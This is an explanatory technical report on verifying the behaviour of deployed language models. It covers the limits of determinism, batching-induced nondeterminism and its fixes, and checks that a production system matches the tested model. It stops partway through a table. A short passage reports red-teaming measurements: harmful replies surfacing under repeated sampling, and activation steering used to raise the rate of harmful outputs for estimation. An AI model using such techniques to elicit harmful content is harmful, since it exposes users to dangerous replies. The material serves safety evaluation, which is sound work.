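# Verifying neural network behaviour on real production inputs

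## What a repeatable output shows about untested inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a collection of examples are close enough to the desired ones. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and put the network to use, for example to sort medical scans or steer a drone. Verifying the network means finding out whether its outputs meet a stated requirement. Engineers can verify conventional software to a large extent by studying its design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for machine learning at present, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and the inner workings are opaque. Most evidence about a network therefore comes from running it on inputs and looking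 at the outputs.

In principle, a network with frozen weights is repeatable, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Its test results therefore seem more durable than those of a clerk, who may answer the same question differently on another day. How much does repeatability help in predicting the network's behaviour on untested inputs?

### Terms, and an invented assistant

We write the network as a function f, where f(x, c) is its output for a request x in a context c. The *context* is everything the model receives besides the user's request: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, retrieved documents, memory and settings. The context may be empty for a small classifier, but for a large language model it is often much longer than the request. A *production input* is a pair (x, c) that reaches the model in real use.

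*Determinism* means that the same input, under the same stated conditions, always gives the same output. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoder then picks one, often at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists what must stay fixed for a model call to be a deterministic function: the weights, the context, the decoding procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment. On a busy server, fixing the numerical environment requires batch invariance, meaning that a request's output does not depend on how many other requests the hardware processes alongside it. The *deployed function* is what the serving system computes in use, with all these details included. We assume for now that it is deterministic and is exactly the function the engineers tested. Both conditions take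 work to meet, but assuming them lets us examine what repeatability shows on its own.

A *specification* states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and an output that breaks it is a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby also count departures from behaviour that people expected but didn't write down, which includes most of a chatbot's behaviour. The *failure rate* is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the output breaks the specification. The distribution must be stated because the same network has different failure rates on different mixes of inputs. The *test distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in testing, and the *deployment distribution* is how often it occurs in real use.

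To illustrate these terms, suppose an online shop runs an assistant built on a language model, and it handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. The shop requires that the assistant never promise a refund that the shop's policy excludes. A conversation fails if any reply makes such a promise, and the shop can tolerate failure in at most 1 conversation in 10,000, or 100 a month.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution, and the shop can expect several kinds. In January, people return Christmas presents, so refund questions make up more of the traffic, but the right answer to each question hasn't changed since November. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A faulty batch of kettles causes label shift, in which a larger share of claims is valid but valid and invalid claims each read as they did before. If the shop then shortens its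 return period from 30 days to 14, the right answers to the same questions change, which is concept shift.

### The inference and a counterexample

Even if a function f is deterministic and gave acceptable outputs on every input in the test set, it may not behave acceptably in use, because it may receive inputs that were not tested.

The argument works for an input in the test set if the specification has not changed, because the old output will come back and will still be acceptable. After the change to 14 days, an assistant whose context does not include the new policy will repeat last month's correct answer word for word, and that answer will now be wrong.

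For any other input, nothing follows. Take a network that should simply return the number it receives, and suppose that the engineers test it at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Here are two functions it might be computing:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At every test point one of the factors in g is zero, so g agrees with f. But at 4, f gives 4 and g gives 28. They also differ within the tested range. At 1.5, f gives 1.5 and g gives about 2.06. Both functions are deterministic, so repeating the four tests would produce identical logs for f and g, however many times an engineer ran them. For any network and any finite test set that leaves some inputs out, we can construct another function in the same way, with the same outputs on the tested inputs and unacceptable outputs everywhere else.

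Training is unlikely to produce a function like g, because trained networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly. A network that handles ten thousand refund questions well will probably handle the next one well too, and testing is useful only because of this tendency. But the prediction depends on generalisation, which is how f behaves between and beyond the test points. Generalisation needs its own empirical evidence, and determinism does not provide any.

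*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with tools. It measured consistency by running each task five times, and robustness partly by giving the agents five rewordings of each instruction, along the lines of "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Many of the models were sensitive to the rewording, though the newest did somewhat better. Most coped well when the experimenters made the tools fail. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones but often less consistent from run to run, so choosing the more consistent model in this sample would often have meant choosing the less robust one.

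An input is the pair (x, c), so it is identical to a tested input only if both x and c match. If the shop's system prompt contains the current date, no conversation tomorrow will match any test from today, even if a customer types the same words.

The same confusion arises with ordinary programs. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a pseudo-random number generator. Its designers make it deterministic so that they can test it, but also make its outputs practically impossible to predict without running it. The paper also describes a program that repeatedly applies a simple quadratic formula to a number and then reports whether the result is below one half. Every step is fixed, yet after enough repetitions a tiny difference in the starting number can change the answer. So a person can know that a function is deterministic,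 and even have its full source code, but be unable to say what it will do with the next input without running it.

### When every case can be run

Sometimes engineers can test every possible input. A network with 20 binary inputs, such as 20 yes-or-no sensor readings that feed an alarm, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible input combinations. At a thousand runs a second, testing them all takes about 17 and a half minutes. If the specification gives the right answer for each case and all the outputs match, the engineers have a complete table of the function and no longer need to predict any outputs.

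Because the network is deterministic, one run per case is enough. If its output could vary randomly for the same readings, one correct output would not guarantee that the next would be correct.

The table has to be complete to count as a proof, though. Suppose the engineers stop after a million cases, all correct. That leaves 48,576 inputs untested. For an alarm that outputs only yes or no, 2^48,576 different functions fit the results so far, and one of them is wrong on every remaining input. Without some further assumption about the network, correct results on 95 per cent of the inputs imply nothing about the other five per cent.

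A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A machine that ran a billion of them a second for the present age of the universe would get through roughly 4 × 10^26. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that no customer would type, but even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be about 10^301 prompts. Even very short texts are too numerous to test exhaustively. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences.

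A test set for a language model is always a tiny fraction of the inputs the model could receive. A mathematical proof can cover an infinite set of inputs for some smaller networks without running each one, but for a large language model in open conversation, engineers must rely on sampling and on arguments about what the sample represents.

### The case for determinism, and the replies

Some writers still put determinism at the centre of AI safety. *Fundamental Determinism of Neural Networks and Security*, posted on the repository Zenodo in December 2025, treats safety as an engineering process in which a network with fixed inputs, weights and execution conditions should always give the same output, and any variation counts as a defect in the hardware, software or algorithm. The Determinism Thesis, from 2026, makes the stronger claim that inference which gives identical results on every hardware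 platform is necessary and sufficient for trustworthy AI, and that fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and alignment presuppose it.

If a system behaves differently each time it runs on the same input, a test result describes only one run, and it is unclear what an engineer has learned about the system. Repeatability is already considered important in older safety-critical fields. For example, Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

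Repeatable output is not necessary for a claim about failure rates. Suppose the shop's assistant samples its replies at random, never words an answer the same way twice, and breaks the refund rule in 1 conversation in 50,000, month after month. It comfortably meets the shop's requirement. A claim about failure rates needs the distribution of outputs to stay stable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this property distributional reproducibility and distinguishes it from getting the same bits back.

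The claim that determinism is sufficient for reliability is weaker still. An assistant that answers every message with "Yes, we will refund you" is fully deterministic, whether or not a refund is due. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat consistency as one dimension of reliability and measure robustness, predictability and safety separately.

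The claim of sufficiency makes more sense if "trustworthy" means only that an outsider can confirm which computation took place. Determinism is well suited to that. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which a suspicious party can have a request run again and compare the two results byte by byte, so one honest copy of the system is enough to expose an operator who cheated. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that accumulated rounding errors can serve as a signature of the hardware and software that produced an output. If the shop's assistant promises a forbidden refund and an auditor repeats the run, the bytes will match, which confirms that the assistant made the promise.

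Critics also argue that determinism can do harm. The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that users may notice a model's mistakes when they vary from run to run, but a mistake that never varies starts to look like normal behaviour. An attack that works every time is also more useful to an attacker than one that works occasionally. In an experiment, Joshi and colleagues rewrote test items from four language-understanding tasks without changing the correct answers. The Claude model they tested kept 79 to 82 per cent of its original accuracy on the rewritten items when the decoder always picked the most likely token, and 85 to 91 per cent when the answer was chosen by majority vote over ten random samples.

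The drop under rewording supports the critics, though the sample includes models as old as GPT-3.5, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison between the two decoders is less convincing as an argument against determinism, because it compares ten attempts with one and the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the voting. An engineer could make the ten-sample vote deterministic too, with the same gain, by fixing the random seeds and the numerical conditions.

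Even these critics want to keep deterministic operation available for engineering work. Suppose a customer complains about a promised refund. With the recorded request and context, an engineer can reproduce the bad reply exactly, then remove one retrieved document or one line of the system prompt and see whether the promise disappears. If the system were random, the promise might disappear by chance. Similarly, when only the weights differ between two runs, any difference in the output comes from the weights. Regression tests also take less work, because the team can store a few thousand inputs with their approved outputs, rerun the inputs after every update, and review only the outputs that changed. All of these uses involve inputs that the team already has on file.

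### Guarantees on average and guarantees for an input

What could the shop reasonably ask for, then, about conversations that have not happened yet?

One candidate is an *average guarantee*, a bound on the failure rate over a whole distribution. With D for the deployment distribution, the shop's target is

P(f(x, c) breaks the specification) ≤ 1/10,000, for (x, c) from D.

A deterministic function f can have a probability of failure because the next input is uncertain, even though f either fails or succeeds on any particular input. Ladkin and colleagues explain this by assigning 1 to every input on which the program succeeds and 0 to every input on which it fails. That assignment is fixed, but the inputs arrive with certain frequencies, so the proportion of zeros among them is a statistical quantity.

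A guarantee about the average failure rate does not limit the rate for any particular customer. Suppose that 60 conversations a month concern gifts bought with a voucher, and that the assistant promises a forbidden refund in all of them and in no others. The overall failure rate is 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the target, but the rate for the voucher customers is 100 per cent. Determinism makes their position slightly worse, because a customer who starts again with the same question in the same context gets the same false promise.

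Protecting those customers requires an *input-conditioned guarantee*, which holds for every input that meets a stated condition, or for one particular input. An example is "Whenever the order includes a voucher, no reply promises a refund that the policy excludes." The complete table for the 20-sensor alarm is also such a guarantee, with a condition that every possible input meets. Passing a test gives a guarantee only for the tested pair (x, c).

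Tests can support an average guarantee, but only under conditions that determinism does not supply. The conditions Bloomfield and Rushby list include selecting tests at random from the operational profile, their name for the pattern of real use. They warn that simply using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. The outputs must also be judged correctly, and the future must resemble the past. Even then, by their rule of thumb, a period of testing without failures gives, in the absence of other information, only about even odds that an equally long period will follow without one. For the shop, 10,000 clean test conversations, about seven hours of its normal traffic, would give roughly a 50% chance that the next 10,000 are clean. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take some 115,000 years to support the failure rates required in aviation, around one in a billion hours.

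## Making outputs reproducible

On a typical server, the shop's assistant would often give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Temperature controls how often the decoder picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

Engineers can now make many models' outputs reproducible, though this slows the models down, from adding a few per cent to the running time to more than doubling it. Reproducible outputs make an assistant easier to test and debug, but there is only weak evidence that they also make it behave better.

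### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The trouble starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in the common double-precision format. When a computer adds a very small number to a very large one, the end of the small number is lost, so the order of the additions affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

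(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact sum of 0.1 and 1e20 has 22 significant digits. The computer rounds it to 1e20, so subtracting 1e20 leaves zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The company also added eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

But the same additions in the same order always round the same way, so something on the server must be changing the order. A graphics processor (GPU) does many additions in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model computes its next token, the order in which the GPU combines the results does not depend on which cores finish first, contrary to a common explanation. For example, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

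Batching changes the order of the additions. To keep the GPU busy, a server processes many requests together, and the kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU) divide the work differently depending on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a kernel that must add four numbers for one request. If the request is alone, two processors share the sum and the kernel computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole requests, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Both methods are valid, but their results may differ in the last digits.

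The batch size depends on how busy the server is. If a customer asks the shop's assistant the same question at 9 a.m. and at noon, the arithmetic may therefore differ slightly, even though neither calculation uses any other customer's words.

This usually doesn't change the reply, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed the chosen token in 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of generation steps across five open-weight models. But each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one change can alter everything after it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal batching. The two replies to a request commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens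 at the same positions.

The new wording may mean the same as the old, but sometimes it changes what an agent does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2 of 188 queries from a test of tool use produced a different function call when only the arrangement of the batch changed. In the shop, the agent could issue a refund instead of looking up an order.

### The experiment and the first fix

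Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

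The company then made the kernels batch-invariant by rewriting the three operations that needed changing, so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. The new kernel computes each token's whole sum of squares on one core, whatever the batch size. Some cores are idle when the batch is small, but the operation is quick anyway.

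Matrix multiplication computes many sums of products. Standard libraries use different kernels for different matrix sizes, and may split each sum between cores when the batch is small. The company used a single kernel configuration for all sizes, which was about 20 per cent slower than the standard library.

Attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, was the hardest operation to make reproducible. Its sums run over the whole conversation so far, which the server may process all at once or in parts, with earlier results stored in a cache. The company first put the cached and new values into one consistent layout, then fixed the size of the pieces into which the kernel splits each sum. A standard kernel might split a sum over 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and a different number of pieces the next. The new kernel always splits it into three pieces of 256 and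 a final piece of 232, so the boundaries stay the same.

With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel.

### Other remedies and their costs

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, both adopted batch-invariant kernels. SGLang's developers, in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was significantly slower. A further drawback is that every request in a batch pays for it. Gond and colleagues served 11 requests at once with SGLang and got 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a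 deterministic reply, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens the fast way, then checks them by running a window of recent tokens through the same model again in a batch of fixed size, where the order of additions is always the same. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If not, it keeps those before the mismatch, takes the token from the check at that point and resumes from there. It also replaces the cached values with those from the check, since small errors in the original values could affect later tokens. Checking is much faster than generating because the GPU can process the whole window in parallel. Only requests that ask for determinism need checking.

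MarginGate saves some of this work by checking a token only when the top two candidates have similar logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible token. On Llama-3.1-8B it checked 18.56 per cent of steps and added 29 per cent to the running time, compared with 64.6 per cent for LLM-42 on the same hardware. Chu and colleagues tried several thresholds for the gap between the top two logits and kept the smallest that made every reply in their calibration runs match. A new prompt could still produce a mismatch where the gap is above the threshold, and MarginGate would not check it. One reasoning model had so many near-ties that MarginGate checked half of its steps and ran slower than LLM-42.

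CoRun keeps the ordinary fast kernels and holds the batch size constant. Zhao and colleagues point out that most of these kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates replies in a batch that always has 256 places, with padding in the empty ones. This suits a busy server, but with only one active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the padded batch exceeded 64 places.

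BlockLock also fixes the batch size, but it processes several prompts together by padding each to a standard width. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it was over three times as fast as their version of CoRun. They used batches of four, though, which is close to the worst case for a system that pads to 256. BlockLock's guarantee applies to one batch size on one deployment, so it would not hold on a server that changes its batch size with the load.

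The table gives each system's overhead relative to standard serving, where its developers reported it. The exception is vLLM's mode, which Zhao and colleagues measured. Models, hardware and workloads differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Method | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Fixed order of addition in every kernel | 88.4 ms per generation step, up from 19.4 ms | Every request pays |
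| SGLang deterministic mode | Fixed order of addition in every kernel | 34% slower on average | Every request pays |
| LLM-42 | Rechecks all tokens of protected requests | 2% lower throughput with 1 request in 11 protected | Cost rises with the share protected |
| MarginGate | Rechecks near-ties | 9% to 85% longer, depending on the model | Threshold rests on calibration |
| CoRun | Prompts processed alone, fixed batch of 256 | 32.6 ms per generation step, up from 19.4 ms | Wasteful on a quiet server |
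| BlockLock | Fixed batch size and prompt widths | 5.4% to 6.9% longer | One batch size per deployment |
| Vosti | Fixed kernels and a machine-checked proof | Slower than standard vLLM, but 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast at generation as its batch-invariant mode | One GPU |

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) questions whether existing deterministic modes do what users expect. It compares the logits from repeated runs while varying the batch, how the server splits the prompt, and the use of the cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, every deterministic configuration of vLLM and SGLang had mismatches in every category, and vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 comparisons that varied how the server split the prompt. A mismatch in logits doesn't always change a token, but these results show that logits can differ between runs even in a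 "deterministic mode", and that a result for one model may not carry over to another.

The cache is a particular concern for the shop because every conversation opens with the same system prompt, which a server will usually compute once and reuse. The first customer after a restart gets a fresh computation, and later customers get the stored one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this effect with each request sent alone, which rules out concurrent requests as the cause. It also notes that SGLang's developers measured the slowdown from their deterministic mode with this kind of cache switched off, so their 34 per cent figure may not apply to a server that relies on it.

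Vosti has a machine-checked proof that, for a fixed model and deployment, the logits at each step depend only on the request's own tokens. The proof relies on some unproved assumptions, including that the GPU compiler works correctly. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

### Reproducible sampling

Outputs can be reproducible without greedy decoding. Many chatbots sample their replies, and using a fixed seed makes the sampling repeatable. The seed is the number from which a pseudo-random generator produces its whole sequence. As Hydari and Iqbal note, a fixed seed doesn't prevent numerical variation, so the server still needs one of the remedies above.

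SGLang's method adds a random amount, computed from the seed, to each token's logit and then picks the token with the highest total. If the assistant's next word is either "exchange", with a logit of 2.0, or "refund", with 1.5, the model's probabilities are about 62 and 38 per cent. One seed might add 0.3 to "exchange" and 1.1 to "refund", giving totals of 2.3 and 2.6, so the assistant writes "refund" every time it uses that seed. The added amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that over many seeds "refund" is chosen about 38 per cent of the time.

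The random numbers used for sampling must also be tied to the request. If they were tied to a position in the batch, a customer's reply could change when another conversation ended and the server moved the request to a different position. CoRun ties them to the request for this reason. In a test with a fixed seed and a temperature of 0.6, it gave identical tokens and probabilities for 32 prompts whether each ran alone or all ran in one batch, although the replies were at most eight tokens long.

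### Whether reproducibility improves behaviour

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. For three small open models, they compared normal sampling with deterministic decoding (temperature zero and batch-invariant inference). With deterministic decoding, the share of tasks solved on all three attempts rose from 12.5 to 18.0 per cent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 per cent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent for Qwen.

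Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between runs, but it also changes which actions the model tends to take. Qwen's success rate on a single attempt also fell, from 32.9 to 29.3 per cent, so greedy decoding seems to have produced worse actions for that model. Using a fixed seed at the old temperature would have separated the two effects in this experiment.

None of the three agents became fully repeatable either. OpenCUA solved 25.9 per cent of tasks once and 18.0 per cent three times out of three, whereas identical runs would have made the two shares equal. The rest of the variation presumably came from the desktop, where a small difference in timing or in a screenshot changes the model's input. In another test, cosmetic changes to the desktop made Claude Sonnet 4.6 significantly less reliable.

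Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, the share solved on all three attempts rose from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent for GPT-5, from 61.2 to 67.3 per cent for Claude, and from 35.7 to 38.2 per cent for Kimi 2.5. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the grading scripts to rewrite the tasks. Still, a developer with an unreliable agent would probably do better to start with the instructions than with the kernels.

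### What greedy tests can miss

Determinism can also make a safety test misleading. Joshi and colleagues argue that a test with greedy decoding sees only one reply per prompt, while users of a sampled system see many. Suppose a customer asks about a worn pair of shoes, and with sampling the assistant promises a forbidden refund 2 per cent of the time. If the correct reply starts with the more likely token and stays ahead at each step, greedy decoding will never show the false promise. The chance that it appears at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance per sample. For 100 samples,

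1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 1 − 0.13 = 0.87.

So a greedy test would show no failures however often the shop repeated it, while 100 sampled replies would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If 10,000 customers a month asked that question and the assistant sampled its answers, about 200 would get the false promise.

A test that uses greedy decoding can also overstate the average failure rate. If the assistant made the false promise 60 per cent of the time with sampling, it might do so every time with greedy decoding.

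Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour greedy tests miss. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and used another model to judge the replies. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

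With so many samples, even a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, by the same formula, mark 63 per cent of the requests as failures for a model that never gave a harmful reply. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge used in that test makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's replies. But in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), where a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times, the reported share of requests with a harmful answer ranged from 50 to 100 per cent depending on the judge.

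Sampling thousands of replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a harmful reply. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

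If the shop's assistant samples in use, the tests should sample too, at the same temperature. If it will run greedily, a greedy test shows how it will reply to the exact input tested. Sampling is still useful in that case, because it can reveal a bad reply that is unlikely for one wording but may be the most likely for another. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To keep sampled tests reproducible, the shop can run each test prompt with seeds 1 to 100, and an engineer can later recreate any bad reply from its seed.

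### Checking reproducibility

A team can check its own server as follows:

1. Record the model version, numerical precision, serving software, type and number of GPUs, decoding settings and seed. Save the exact tokens that the model receives.
2. Choose a few dozen real requests, short and long, and let the replies run to their normal length. An eight-token test would have missed the split in the Feynman replies at token 103.
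3. Run each request alone several times, then in batches of different sizes with different companions. Count the distinct replies. In one of LMSYS's tests, 50 trials gave 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.
4. Repeat the runs with an empty cache, with a full one, and under realistic load.
5. Compare the logits as well as the text, if the software makes them available.

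The check fails if the same request and seed produce more than one distinct reply, and the way the replies differ often indicates the cause. If they match for a long stretch and then diverge, this suggests that rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens. If they differ from the first token, the team should first confirm that the prompt, seed and settings were the same. If they differ only after an earlier request has filled the cache, the cache is probably the cause.

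If the replies vary when the request runs alone with the same cache state, one of the kernels may be producing different results from identical inputs. Qi and colleagues found this on Nvidia's H100 GPU with the default attention software. At step 280 of one reply, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which swapped the top two tokens. Turning that software off made the replies identical.

A few dozen replies can all match even if the output occasionally differs. "New York City" appeared in 8 of the 1,000 Feynman runs, and at that rate a set of 50 runs would include it only about a third of the time. Comparing logits is a more sensitive test because it can reveal a difference in the arithmetic before any token changes.

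## Checking that the deployed system computes the tested function

Test results apply to customers' requests only if the system that handles those requests computes the function that the engineers tested. Two systems can load the same published weights and still compute different functions, because the output also depends on how the provider compresses the weights, which compiler and chips it uses, which server receives the request and which code picks the next token.

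Someone who has the weights can detect most differences between the deployed system and the tested model by rerunning recorded requests on a trusted copy of the model. A customer who can only send requests and read replies has to use statistical tests, which are good at detecting a completely different model but can miss slight or rare faults.

### How the same weights give different functions

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns and a 4-bit format has 16, so quantising the weights from 16 bits to 4 changes nearly all of them slightly. A provider can also quantise the cache of earlier results without changing the weights.

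Hardware and software libraries can also change what a model computes. Cankaya ran one prompt through the same Qwen model on seven Nvidia products. Those whose arithmetic units share a design, such as the H100 and H200, gave identical results, but the A100's results differed from the H100's. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100. Quantisation and numerical precision had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and the type of GPU.

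The code that picks tokens can also have bugs. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found a bug in the code that restricts which token the model can produce next so that the output has a required format. The bug sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence, and affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team also found that Codex did slightly worse on some older hardware, and stopped using that hardware.

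### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025, although nobody had changed the models.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent,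 had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The company reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in top-k, the operation that finds the most probable candidates for the next token. Its history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

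In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to remove the disagreement, and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate version of top-k. The approximation was supposed to be wrong only about the least likely candidates, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

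An engineer who tested only at an unaffected batch size could have repeated the test indefinitely without seeing this bug. Whether it appeared also depended on the surrounding operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. The company went back to the older code and then adopted an exact but slightly slower version of top-k.

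### Why the benchmarks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried the change on a small group of users. Anthropic says these evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged token may not lead to a wrong final answer. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

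A benchmark can easily miss a routing error. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, but only 70 per cent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent of requests go there, the average falls to 79.92 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the change would be too small to detect. Even if 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by only 1.6 points. A benchmark run on a separate test server would bypass the faulty routing entirely.

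The company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and use evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones. It also added a check for unexpected characters. Another approach is to check whether the production system produced the tokens it should have, instead of scoring the quality of its output.

### Comparing tokens with a trusted copy

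Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose two such checks. Token-DiFR needs only the tokens of a reply, the random seed and the sampling settings. It works as follows:

1. The provider generates a reply using an agreed seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. As with LLM-42's checks, this is faster than generating the reply again.
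3. At each position, the verifier adds the random amounts from the same seed to the copy's logits, and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The score is that total minus the total for the token the provider returned. The verifier caps very large scores so that a few outliers don't dominate.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from correctly configured systems.

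In the earlier example, the shop's assistant chose between "exchange" and "refund", with totals of 2.3 and 2.6. The trusted copy would pick "refund". The score is 0 if the production system also wrote "refund" and 0.3 if it wrote "exchange". Rounding could explain one such gap, but frequent gaps suggest that the production system is computing something else.

The check needs many tokens because a damaged model still produces the same token as the original most of the time. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, correctly configured systems running the same serving software matched the trusted copy's token at least 97 per cent of the time, while models with 4-bit weights matched it 92 or 93 per cent of the time.

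Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal activity, which can reveal a difference even when the tokens match. At each position, the model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. The provider compresses this list to perhaps eight numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, and sends them with the reply. The verifier uses the same matrix to compress the trusted copy's list, then measures the distance between the two short lists. If the provider used different weights, the short lists will usually be further apart than rounding can explain.

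The table shows how many tokens each check needed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. A check had enough tokens when a randomly chosen batch from the faulty system would score higher than one from a correct system more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
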